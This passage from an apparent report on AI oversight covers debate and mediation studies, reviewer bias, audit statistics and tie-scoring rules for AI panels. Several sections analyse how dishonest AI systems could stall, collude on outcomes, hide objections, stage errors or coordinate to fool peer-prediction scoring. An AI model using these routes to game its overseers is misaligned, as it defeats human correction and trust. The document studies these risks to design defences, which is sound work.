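The researchers used 620 multiple-choice questions from three expert-level tests. On each question, the two systems in a pair had initially disagreed and one of them was right. One pair was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, acted as judges.

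| How the answer is chosen | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge reads a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge reads the joint search for the crux | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always follow the stronger system | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate was no better than chance here, since a coin toss between the two systems' answers would have been right half the time. Mediation was clearly better, but an overseer who followed the system with the better record would have been right slightly more often on average, without any discussion or judge. Only GLM and Kimi did better with discussion.

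Mediation also removed nearly every tie. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 607 of 619 exchanges ended in agreement, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of them. Yet the reported accuracies imply that the judge's final answer was wrong in about 229 cases, so more than a third of the agreed answers were wrong. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. An overseer who referred only the 12 cases still in dispute would have accepted over 200 errors.

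She could not have used the systems' stated confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues counted high, medium and low confidence as 75%, 50% and 25%, and measured the average squared gap between that figure and the outcome (100% if right, 0% if wrong). The gap was about 0.1 when a system chose the right answer and about 0.5 when it chose the wrong one. A system that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 and 0.56, so these systems must have been about equally confident either way.

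Whether mediation is worthwhile depends on who makes the final decision. If she accepts every agreement, her accuracy is roughly

*T* + *q* × *D*,

where *T* is the share of cases that end in agreement on the right answer, *D* is the share still in dispute, and *q* is her chance of picking the right side of a dispute. Without mediation her accuracy is *q*. The figures above give a *T* of about 62% and a *D* of 2%. A reviewer who can only guess between the two sides therefore improves from 50% to 63%, but one who gets 75% of disputes right falls to between 63% and 64%. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the judge. Mediation beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges and lost to it by about 3 points with stronger ones.

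If the reviewer is an expert, the overseer can use the procedure to find the main point of disagreement and refer the case even if the systems have since agreed. Jiang and colleagues assume that both systems are honest. GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its recorded moves, so the outcome depended mostly on Claude. Any system that would not change its answer would have the same influence over such a partner, whether or not it was right.

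### What the reviewer sees, and when

A reviewer who starts from an AI system's answer tends to accept it. In the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers each faced 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong.

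Some participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4, which is weak evidence from someone who doesn't know where to look. Participants finished with 73% to 74% accuracy, and GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer without research. Half of them also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4, which didn't improve their accuracy. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions would help a non-expert find the right one. GPT-4 is an old model, but a newer, more accurate one gives people even more reason to defer.

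The overseer can reduce this anchoring by controlling the order in which the reviewer sees things.

1. Give her the question in neutral words, the source documents, the deadline and the action that applies in the meantime. She records her own answer and a probability. If she has no view yet, she records that.
2. Give her the exact point in dispute, the remaining candidate answers in random order, and the evidence for each that she can check herself, such as a page, a line of code or a test result. She checks it and records her answer again, with what she checked.
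3. Open the systems' sealed first answers and the record of which system changed its answer and why. If this changes her mind, she adds a new answer and leaves the earlier ones in place.

The overseer should withhold the vote count, the systems' names, their stated confidence and the verdict the procedure would have given until the reviewer has finished the second step. The overseer can also withhold the systems' full arguments until then, because a well-written argument may persuade the reviewer without giving her anything to check. Stronger judges learned from debates in the study by Jiang and colleagues, so an expert should be able to read the whole exchange afterwards.

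In the notice-period case, the reviewer first reads the contract and amendment and reaches her own answer. She then learns that the systems disagree about the signatures. If the signature page is missing, she knows which document to request. She doesn't need to know that two of the three systems favoured 60 days.

A reviewer's answer is also more informative if she hasn't seen how the systems voted. Suppose the systems' record gives one answer an 80% chance of being right, and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time independently chooses the same answer. The odds that the answer is right are then 4 × 9, or 36 to 1, a probability of 97%. If she chose it because most of the systems did, this calculation counts their votes twice, and the true probability may be little more than 80%.

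This order takes longer than showing her everything at once. If the dispute is over something as simple as a signature, she can start with the second step.

### Reviewers who are not experts

Sometimes the only available reviewer can't fully check the claims she has to weigh. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied how people who already hold strong views handle such claims. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

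Each judge first gave an answer and a confidence rating, then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers over three rounds or one copy that argued for an assigned answer. The assigned answer was right about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and each took about 11 minutes.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
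|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptical judges. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with a single adviser, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, though the smaller difference could be chance. Much of the advantage came from judges who kept a right answer. When a single adviser argued against a judge who was right, the judge still had the right answer at the end in only 49% of sessions. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of their sessions with a single adviser and in 8.6% of their debates.

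Debate was less effective at changing the minds of people who were confidently wrong. Among judges who started out wrong with at least 70% confidence, a third ended up right after a debate, compared with 42% after consulting the single adviser. This difference could also be due to chance.

Judges were overconfident in both settings. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, so their confidence was barely informative, and 0.335 after a single adviser, so it was misleading. An overseer shouldn't treat a lay reviewer's "90% sure" as a 90% chance of being right.

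The conference abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers human judgments of climate change claims. It reports an advantage for debate of 4% to 10% across COVID-19 and climate change. The overall gap for COVID-19 was 10 points, so the effect on climate claims was probably smaller.

The comparison favours debate because the single adviser was wrong so often, whereas a real adviser would choose its own answer and usually be right. *Confirmation bias* reports no known public test with human judges in which an oversight procedure had done better than a frontier model that chose its own answer.

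An accuracy of 70% is also low for someone who makes the final decision. In the hospital example, a reviewer with that accuracy was worth consulting in only a narrow range of cases. The overseer gains more from finding a reviewer who knows the subject than from improving how a lay reviewer hears the arguments.

### Checking an objection instead of repeating it

Even a good objection is useful only if the reviewer follows it up. Elasky and colleagues measured how often AI judges did this. In their experiments, a model wrote a program or solved a puzzle, and another copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the result and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of a judge that read only the first model's defence of its own work, and scored the judges by macro-F1, which weights performance on right and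 wrong solutions equally.

The last two columns of this table give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done some checking of its own.

| Stronger model and judge | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
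| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three judges kept checking when a critic appeared, and they accepted fewer wrong solutions. The other two checked less and tended to treat the critic's message as testimony, summarising what each side had claimed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains that their critics were also little or no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Five judge-critic pairs are too few to separate the effect of a weak critic from that of a judge who doesn't check.

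Two of the cases are useful to anyone who trains reviewers. In one, a program had to build a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. For *n* points the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge worked through the problem's examples, found no fault and accepted the program. When a critic was added, it pointed out that three points can't give a total of 3, because the minimum is 5. The judge checked this for itself and rejected the program.

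In the other case, a program gave the right result for every whole number except zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge wrote out a table of checks, but its check for zero relied on a special case that wasn't in the code. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

A list of completed checks is weak evidence that the reviewer did them. The overseer can ask for something the reviewer could only have got by doing the work, such as the program's output for an input of zero or a copy of the signature page. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic before relying on it. On cases with known answers, the designer first measures whether the critic is more accurate than the judge alone, then reads some transcripts to see whether the judge follows up on the critic's objections.

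### When there are too many cases

A reviewer with too many cases will check less. Software companies already have this problem because AI systems now write code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the proposed changes.

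The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. An overseer who plans for a given number of reviews should therefore count only careful ones, since the total can rise while the amount of checking stays the same.

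It is less clear how much harm this did. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and follow-up repairs didn't become more common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects. The AI reviews may also have caught some of the problems people no longer looked for. The company gave its staff AI tools without spending limits, so other companies may see smaller increases in volume.

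AI-written work may also need more attention per case. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-written changes receive no review.

Delays soon build up if disputes arrive even slightly faster than reviewers can examine them. If 60 disputes arrive each day and the reviewers can examine 50 carefully, the queue grows by ten a day. After 20 working days, a new case waits four days. The reviewers will then be under pressure to approve cases without checking them, which is worse than a backlog because those cases will be recorded as reviewed.

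The overseer can limit the number of cases per reviewer and decide in advance which disputes get the default verdict once reviewers reach that limit. She can also group cases by their crux. If 40 supplier contracts contain the same unclear amendment, one reviewer can check that the wording is identical, interpret it once, and apply the answer to all of them.

### Checking the rule while it runs

The overseer can use reviewers' decisions to check whether the rule is working. For each system, she should count how often reviewers reject its answer in a referred dispute, with separate counts for approvals and objections. Suppose reviewers have rejected one system's answer in 25% of disputes. If they then reject its answer in 20 of the next 50, the rate has risen to 40%. A rise that large would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so she should find out what has changed.

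These counts measure agreement with the reviewers, who can be wrong. They are also misleading if the reviewers know which system gave which answer and favour the one with the better reputation. If reviewers nearly always confirm the answer that was ahead before the referral, the overseer may be referring too many easy cases, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. She can find out which by adding some cases where she knows the leading answer is wrong.

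Referred disputes reveal nothing about wrong consensus, so the overseer also needs random checks of unanimous cases. Suppose people check 300 and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%. So 300 audited cases without an error support the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of unanimous answers are wrong. For other sample sizes, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases, so supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases, all without an error.

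| Errors found in 300 cases | Observed error rate | Highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

The calculation assumes that the auditors notice every error. If they miss 30% of errors, the upper limit on the error rate after finding none in 300 cases rises to about 1.4%. Auditors who see the agreed answer first will probably miss more errors, given how the freelancers in *Confirmation bias* behaved. The overseer can mix unanimous cases in with the disputed ones and have reviewers answer all of them from the documents alone, so that they don't know which cases are audits.

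If only 150 of the 300 cases are hard, finding no errors supports an upper limit no tighter than 2% on the error rate for hard cases. Agreements that the systems reached only after disagreeing need their own sample. In the debates between three models described earlier, about a quarter of these agreements were wrong. At that rate, an overseer who audited just 11 of them would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error.

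Three hundred audits amount to about five per working day over three months. If a system changes during that time, the earlier cases don't support a claim about the new version, and the count has to start again.

### When the reviewer cannot decide either

The reviewer won't be able to settle some disputes either. She needs a way to report this, because if she has to pick a side, she will guess, and her guess will enter the record as a finding. She should also state what stopped her. If a document is missing, the next step is to request it. If she lacks the expertise, the case can go to a specialist. If the dispute is about values, it can go to whoever sets the priority.

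A second referral has to be worth its own cost. Suppose the first programmer can't tell whether the hospital's repair is sound, and its chance of being sound is still 50%. Rejecting it has an average cost of 0.5 of a day. A second programmer costs 0.3 of a day, and if she also fails to decide, the overseer will reject the repair anyway. If *u* is the chance that she fails, and she is always right when she does decide, the average cost of asking her is

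0.3 + 0.5 × *u*.

This is less than 0.5 only if *u* is below 40%, so the overseer should ask a second programmer only if that programmer has more than a 60% chance of reaching an answer. A programmer with the same training and documents as the first probably doesn't have that good a chance, but one who can run the repair on a test system might.

If no further review is worthwhile, the default verdict applies, and the overseer should choose an action she can undo if better evidence appears. The case should stay marked as unresolved and not count as a win for either system. Since nobody knows the right answer, it shouldn't be added to the labelled cases used to set the threshold. The overseer should still count such cases when she reports how well the procedure works, because leaving out the hardest ones would make the procedure look more accurate than it is.

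## What a tie pays a dishonest system

Neither system wins an unresolved case, but if the systems are in training, the designer still has to score each of them for it. A high score gives the losing side a reason to stall, as mentioned at the start. If the score is low, a system will learn to avoid ties, and it can do so by agreeing with an answer it has reason to think false.

### The score for a tie

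Let a win pay 1, a loss 0 and a tie *t* to each side. A decided debate then pays the two sides 1 in total and a tie pays them 2*t*, so a tie changes their combined score by

2*t* − 1.

If each side's score for a tie, *t*, is 0.6, the two sides together gain 0.2 by stalling. A tie gives a side a higher expected score whenever its chance of winning is below *t*, so in a close debate, where both chances lie between 40% and 60%, neither side has an incentive to finish.

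If *t* is 0.4, the two sides together get 0.2 less from a tie than from a clear result. Two evenly matched sides can then do better by tossing a coin beforehand to decide which will give way, since each gets 0.5 on average instead of 0.4. The overseer sees a clear verdict that is unrelated to the truth. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters may collude, each keeping quiet about the other's faults, if both lose something from an inconclusive debate.

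At exactly one half, the total is always 1. One side's gain is the other's loss, so no agreement between them can benefit both.

| Tie pays each side | Combined effect of a tie | Who prefers a tie to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.2 | Any side with less than a 60% chance of winning, so both sides in a close debate |
| 0.5 | 0 | The side that expects to lose |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | Any side with less than a 40% chance |
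| 0 | −1 | Nobody |

If a tie is worth 0.5, the natural starting value for *t*, the losing side has a motive to stall. A dishonest debater with a 30% chance of winning gains 0.2 by forcing a tie. Lowering *t* to 0.3 removes that debater's motive, but one with a 10% chance would still gain from a tie. Only a *t* of zero removes the motive for everyone, and it gives an honest debater who can't find the flaw in a false argument nothing for holding out. Even then, a losing debater has some reason to confuse the judge. Kovařík and Carey point out that a player behind in a game like Go may complicate the position just to make the result less predictable.

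Sports leagues have made both kinds of mistake. Football used to award two points for a win and one for a draw, so *t* was one half. Most leagues now award three for a win, so *t* is one third. In *Three-Point-For-Win in Soccer*, Shepotylo (2010) argues that the three-point rule encourages teams to collude. Two teams that meet twice get three points each if they take turns winning, but only two each if they draw both matches.

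North American ice hockey made the opposite change in 1999, when the league let a team that lost in overtime keep one point. A win is worth two, so a game decided in overtime now gave the teams three points in total. If half of all overtime games produce a winner, reaching overtime is worth 1.25 points to each team on average, which corresponds to a *t* of 0.625. In *Fit to be Tied*, Abrevaya (2004) found that overtime became more exciting, as the league had hoped, but also more frequent. Lillich, writing for Purdue University's news service, reported that the data covered 7,821 games. The share of ties would have fallen from 14.1% to 11% if teams had not reached overtime more often.

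Payoffs seem to predict the direction of such changes better than their size. Longley and Sankaran (2007), in *The Incentive Effects of Overtime Rules in Professional Hockey*, use a different model from Abrevaya's, and in their model playing for overtime doesn't benefit every team. *Why the three-point rule failed to sufficiently reduce the number of draws* reports that football draws became only slightly rarer and were still 18% more common than expected. Leagues that changed what a loss was worth had more success. Trained models may respond to payoffs more or less strongly than footballers do. A designer can measure the response by training the same system with two values of *t* and comparing how often it ties on questions with known answers.

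### Adding a review

Suppose a reviewer examines every tie, and the side she finds wrong pays a penalty *f*. If she is right 90% of the time, the dishonest debater with a 30% chance of winning pays 0.9 × *f* on average. This cancels the gain of 0.2 when *f* is about 0.22. If she examines only a quarter of ties, *f* has to be four times as large, or about 0.89. In general, for a debater with a chance *p* of winning, a share *r* of ties that go to review and a reviewer who is right with probability *q*, the penalty that removes the gain is

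*f* = (*t* − *p*) / (*r* × *q*).

| Reviewer's accuracy | Penalty if she reviews every tie | Penalty if she reviews a quarter | Honest side's average penalty per tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 70% | 0.29 | 1.14 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the reviewer is guessing. A large enough penalty still deters stalling, but the honest side loses just as much, so the penalty doesn't select against lying.

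The difference matters most for an honest debater who has only a 40% chance of winning because the error in her opponent's argument is well hidden. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, a tie is worth 0.48 to her after the average penalty, so she does better by holding out for the review, while the liar with a 30% chance no longer does. If the reviewer guesses, a tie is worth 0.30 to either of them, so the honest debater does better by letting the judge decide. A reviewer who reads only the same arguments is likely to be close to guessing in these cases.

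The overseer doesn't know each debater's chance of winning, so she has to set the penalty for the worst case, a debater who is certain to lose and therefore gains 0.5 from a tie. Removing that gain takes a penalty of 0.56 if she reviews everything and 2.22 if she reviews a quarter. The penalty also falls on honest mistakes, because the reviewer learns which side was wrong but not whether it lied. Kovařík and Carey mention a further debate about whether a debater argued fairly, but warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question.

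Another drawback of a penalty is that it can restore the two sides' reason to agree beforehand on who wins. With *t* at one half and *f* at 0.22, they receive a total of only 0.78 from a tie that goes to review, the same as with a *t* of 0.39 and no review.

The overseer can avoid this by making the side found wrong pay the other side. Call the payment *s*. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the liar pays *s* nine times in ten and receives it once, for an average loss of 0.8 × *s*, so a payment of 0.25 removes the gain of 0.2. The honest side then gets 0.7 from a tie on average, exactly what she could have expected from a decision, and the total stays at 1. The payment needed when every tie goes to review is

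*s* = (*t* − *p*) / (2*q* − 1).

The payment needed rises to 0.5 if the reviewer is right 70% of the time and to 2 if she is right 55% of the time. At 50%, no payment works. For training, I would choose this payment over a plain penalty, because it fails visibly when the reviews are no better than chance.

### Gains outside the score

So far, the debaters have had only their score at stake. In practice, somebody may want the question to stay open. A supplier may profit if nobody settles the meaning of a contract before Friday's deadline. The company that sells the hospital's old appointment software benefits from every tie over a replacement if a tie keeps the old software running. An AI system that acts for one of these parties, or has aims of its own, values a tie at *t* plus some outside benefit. If that benefit is 0.3, the debater with a 30% chance of winning gains 0.5 by stalling, and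 the penalty needed rises from 0.22 to 0.56.

A lower score may also have no effect on a system that has finished training. The penalty then has to fall on whoever benefits from the delay, for example by charging a party for the review if its objection fails.

The default verdict can matter more to a dishonest system than the tie itself. If every unresolved repair counts as rejected, a system that wants rejection can get it by forcing a tie, so *t* hardly matters to it. The overseer can keep that default and still limit stalling by putting the burden of production, described earlier, on whoever objects.

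Finally, a party may benefit from causing more ties than the reviewers can examine. Suppose they can examine 50 a day. If 50 arrive, they examine them all and a penalty of 0.22 is enough. If 200 arrive, they examine only a quarter and the penalty has to be 0.89. Each tie beyond the 50th therefore lowers the expected penalty for causing any of the others. The overseer can respond by raising the penalty as the share of ties reviewed falls, counting how many ties each system takes part in, and randomly choosing which ties to examine, so that nobody can tell in advance which will escape review.

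### Why a system might hide a disagreement

The penalties that discourage false disputes also discourage honest objections. Suppose system A answers a question and system B thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is wrong. If B agrees, the answer goes through. If B objects, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time decides between them, and the loser pays *f*. She will uphold the objection with probability

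0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

Objecting therefore lowers B's score by 0.42 × *f* on average, while agreeing doesn't lower it at all, so B scores better by conceding even though it estimates that A is probably wrong.

B could also avoid the dispute by copying A's answer from the start or by persuading A to adopt B's, and the overseer would see agreement either way. Even without such a penalty, the debates among three models described earlier ended in wrong consensus far more often than in a tie.

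The easiest remedy is to seal each system's first answer, as in the recording procedure above, so that B can't copy A. But if disagreement is penalized, B still does best to submit the answer it expects from A, which is easy to guess when both are copies of one model. The designer can remove this motive by scoring the sealed answer only on whether it is right, in cases where someone learns the correct answer. The later discussion then doesn't affect the score, so a system has no reason to concede falsely or to put much effort into discussing.

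### Paying for dissent

The overseer can pay a system a reward *d* when a reviewer upholds its objection. If *u* is the chance of that, objecting pays when

*u* × *d* > (1 − *u*) × *f*.

When *d* equals *f*, a system objects only if it thinks the reviewer will probably agree. That is too cautious for the hospital, where approving a faulty repair is ten times as bad as rejecting a sound one. Suppose the overseer wants to hear every objection that has at least a 20% chance of being right. At that threshold, with the same reviewer, *u* is 0.26, so *d* must be at least 2.85 times *f*.

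Such a large reward has two drawbacks. First, the pair can now gain from an error. If A gives a wrong answer and B exposes it, B receives *d* and A loses *f*, so together they gain *d* − *f*. They come out ahead only if *d* is larger than *f*. At 2.85 times *f*, they gain 1.85 × *f* for each error that A makes and B reports. The overseer has to choose between encouraging doubtful objections and removing any reason to stage errors.

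The other drawback is that reviewers sometimes uphold empty objections. Suppose A is right 95% of the time and B objects at random. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time upholds 14% of these objections, about two thirds of them by mistake. At this level of reward, B still loses on average. But if the reviewer is right only 70% of the time, she upholds 32%, and B gains on average by objecting at random. The overseer should therefore measure her reviewers' accuracy on cases where she knows the answer before offering a large reward.

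She could instead make silence risky by having auditors check 5% of agreed answers and penalizing both systems for each wrong answer found. Neither system would then gain by staging an error. But because audits are so rare, the penalty must be more than 14 times *f* for B to object in the first example. Raising the audit rate to 20% reduces this minimum to under four times *f*.

### Rewards that do not depend on agreement

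Both motives disappear if agreement has no effect on what a system earns. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies this for students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or glance at its length and formatting. Glancing takes no effort and shows every student the same thing, so students can use it to agree on marks unrelated to quality.

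In the scheme that Gao and colleagues favour, a teaching assistant marks a random sample of the essays. Students earn a reward for matching her marks in the sample and a fixed payment for every other essay. Suppose there are two possible marks, the reward for a match is 1 and careful reading costs a student 0.06 in effort. A careful student matches the assistant 80% of the time and one who glances matches 50% of the time. If the assistant checks a share *c* of the essays, careful reading pays when

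0.8 × *c* − 0.06 > 0.5 × *c*,

which means checking more than 20% of them. This is true whatever the other students do.

Suppose the scheme instead pays students for matching each other on the essays that the assistant doesn't check. If everybody glances, they always match. If everybody reads carefully and their errors are independent, they match 68% of the time. Careful reading by everybody then pays better than universal glancing only if the assistant checks more than about 61% of the essays, three times as many as without the reward for agreement.

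Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for schemes that reward students by comparing their reports and don't require knowledge of how those reports are distributed. Suppose glancing is a stable choice for the group and rewards everyone more than honesty when effort is ignored and nobody checks. Then such a scheme, combined with spot checks, needs at least as many checks as the scheme with fixed payments. All the general schemes they knew of met this condition under fairly natural assumptions. They also report that a grading system with fixed payments worked well over three years in a large class.

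An overseer could therefore separate two decisions that a tie rule usually combines. She can use disagreement to choose which cases a person reviews, and score the systems only on a random sample of all cases, tied or not. A system then gains no points by creating or hiding a tie.

The separation has drawbacks. The overseer could not train on reviewers' findings about which system was right in the ties they examine. A sample of 4% would also give systems little reason to do checking that takes effort. With the figures above, careful work would benefit a system only if the effort counted as a loss of less than 0.012. The scheme also needs somebody who can answer the sampled questions, and it does not address what a system gains outside the score.

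### What peer prediction proves

Peer prediction tries to reward honesty when nobody can supply the right answer. It scores each participant by how well its report helps to predict the others' reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A separate model, called the expert although it can be small and weak, estimates the probability of system B's answer, then reads system A's answer and estimates it again. A's score is

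log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer).

On a base-2 scale, A scores 1 if the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and −1 if it falls to 0.2. A can score well without agreeing with B, because a system that can answer a tricky question correctly may also help the expert foresee a typical mistake.

Qiu and colleagues give two guarantees. If all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, so no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium pays any of them more. If their beliefs differ within limits, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium, as long as there are enough participants and experts. With *I* for the largest amount by which one answer can change the log-probability of another, *L* for the largest difference between two systems' beliefs on the same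 scale, *k* possible answers, a permitted gain from lying of ε and a permitted chance of failure of δ, the number required of each is

16 × (*I* + *L*)/ε × log((*I* + *L*)/ε + *k*/δ).

If *I* + *L* is 1, ε is 0.1, δ is 5% and there are four possible answers, that comes to about 720 participants and 720 experts. No overseer will run a panel that large, so the evidence for smaller panels has to come from experiments.

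In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer-prediction scores from an expert with only 135 million parameters. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy and did better than when a 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly. With only two systems, where any disagreement leaves a vote tied, the scores also often distinguished an honest system from a deceptive one.

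Weak experts worked better than strong ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert has to rely on A's answer to predict B's, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more, while a strong expert can work out much of the question alone. The correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. The correlation also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematical fields but −0.56 in general knowledge, where the scores favoured less accurate models. A designer would have to test the expert on her own kind of question before using it.

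The guarantees also cover only a participant that lies alone. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, Qiu and colleagues found that honest systems scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive systems scored higher when two or three were. Results were better with a much smaller expert, though mixed when three participants were deceptive. The objection from peer grading probably applies as well, because language models can detect many features of a question besides its answer, such as its wording and format, and could coordinate on those.

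### What help-seeking systems prove

A different body of theory starts from a single system that learns to act like a person and asks her when it is unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes such a system, which considers many candidate models of how the person behaves.

1. It weights each model by how well it has predicted the person's past choices.
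2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the models above it.
3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
4. It acts with those probabilities and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the person.

Suppose the system keeps two models. The first gives "60 days" a probability of 0.9 and "30 days" 0.1, while the second gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The lowest probability is 0.7 for "60 days" and 0.1 for "30 days". These add up to 0.8, so the system asks for help 20% of the time. If the second model had given "60 days" only 0.1, the lowest probabilities would add up to 0.2 and the system would ask 80% of the time. This rule asks for help more often as the disagreement grows, unlike a rule that refers every tie.

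Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rarer over time. If θ is the chance of asking at a given step, *A* the number of possible actions and *w* the starting weight of the correct model, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

*A* × (24/*w* + 12) / α³.

They also prove that the correct model always stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. As long as it does, the system never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. An event that would be very unlikely with the person in charge therefore stays unlikely, although the bound on its probability shrinks slowly.

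The bound on requests is too loose to predict a reviewer's workload. With two actions, a starting weight of 1% and an α of 0.1%, it allows a sum of almost 5 trillion. In a small but more encouraging simulation, the system used about half a million candidate models to recommend restaurants to three demanding clients of a travel agency. It asked for help about 490 times on average over roughly 12,300 expected recommendations, and no client left. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) still lists the continuing need for a person as a possible drawback of the method.

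Related systems ask for help for different reasons. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a system that defers to a mentor more often when the mentor might achieve much more than the system would. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes another that needs less and less help and may eventually outperform its mentor, but the paper's proof does not guarantee safety.

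These results assume that one of the candidate models is correct, which is unlikely for a real person. Cohen and colleagues also can't offer general guidance on choosing α. A more basic limit for an overseer is that a dishonest system on a panel might cause or avoid a referral on purpose, whereas the candidate models are hypotheses with nothing to gain from one.

Each request for help tests the models that caused it, and this feature still carries over to panels. Suppose two models start with equal weight, and the person repeatedly chooses an action that one model gives a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Each answer divides the second model's relative weight by nine, so with an α of 1% it drops out after three requests. An overseer can do something similar by giving a system's objections less weight each time a reviewer rejects one. But a system that lied only in a few cases that mattered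 to it would keep its full weight until one of those cases reached a person.

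## How many dishonest systems a panel can withstand

Scoring can't restrain a system that gains something outside the score, so the overseer also needs a procedure that still works when some panel members lie. Her main choice is how many systems must support an answer before it is accepted.

### Counting votes

Suppose *n* systems answer a question, every honest system gives the right answer, and the procedure accepts an answer if at least *k* systems give it. Dishonest systems can force an abstention by not giving the right answer. This takes *n* − *k* + 1 of them, because it leaves only *k* − 1 honest votes. To force a false answer, *k* of them have to agree on it.

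| Systems | Votes required | Dissenters who can force an abstention | Colluders who can force an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

With two systems and a unanimity rule, either system can produce a tie at any time, and the votes don't show which one lied. Adding a third system prevents this if two votes are enough to decide. In general, a panel needs 2*f* + 1 systems and a threshold of *f* + 1 votes to stop *f* dishonest members from forcing either outcome.

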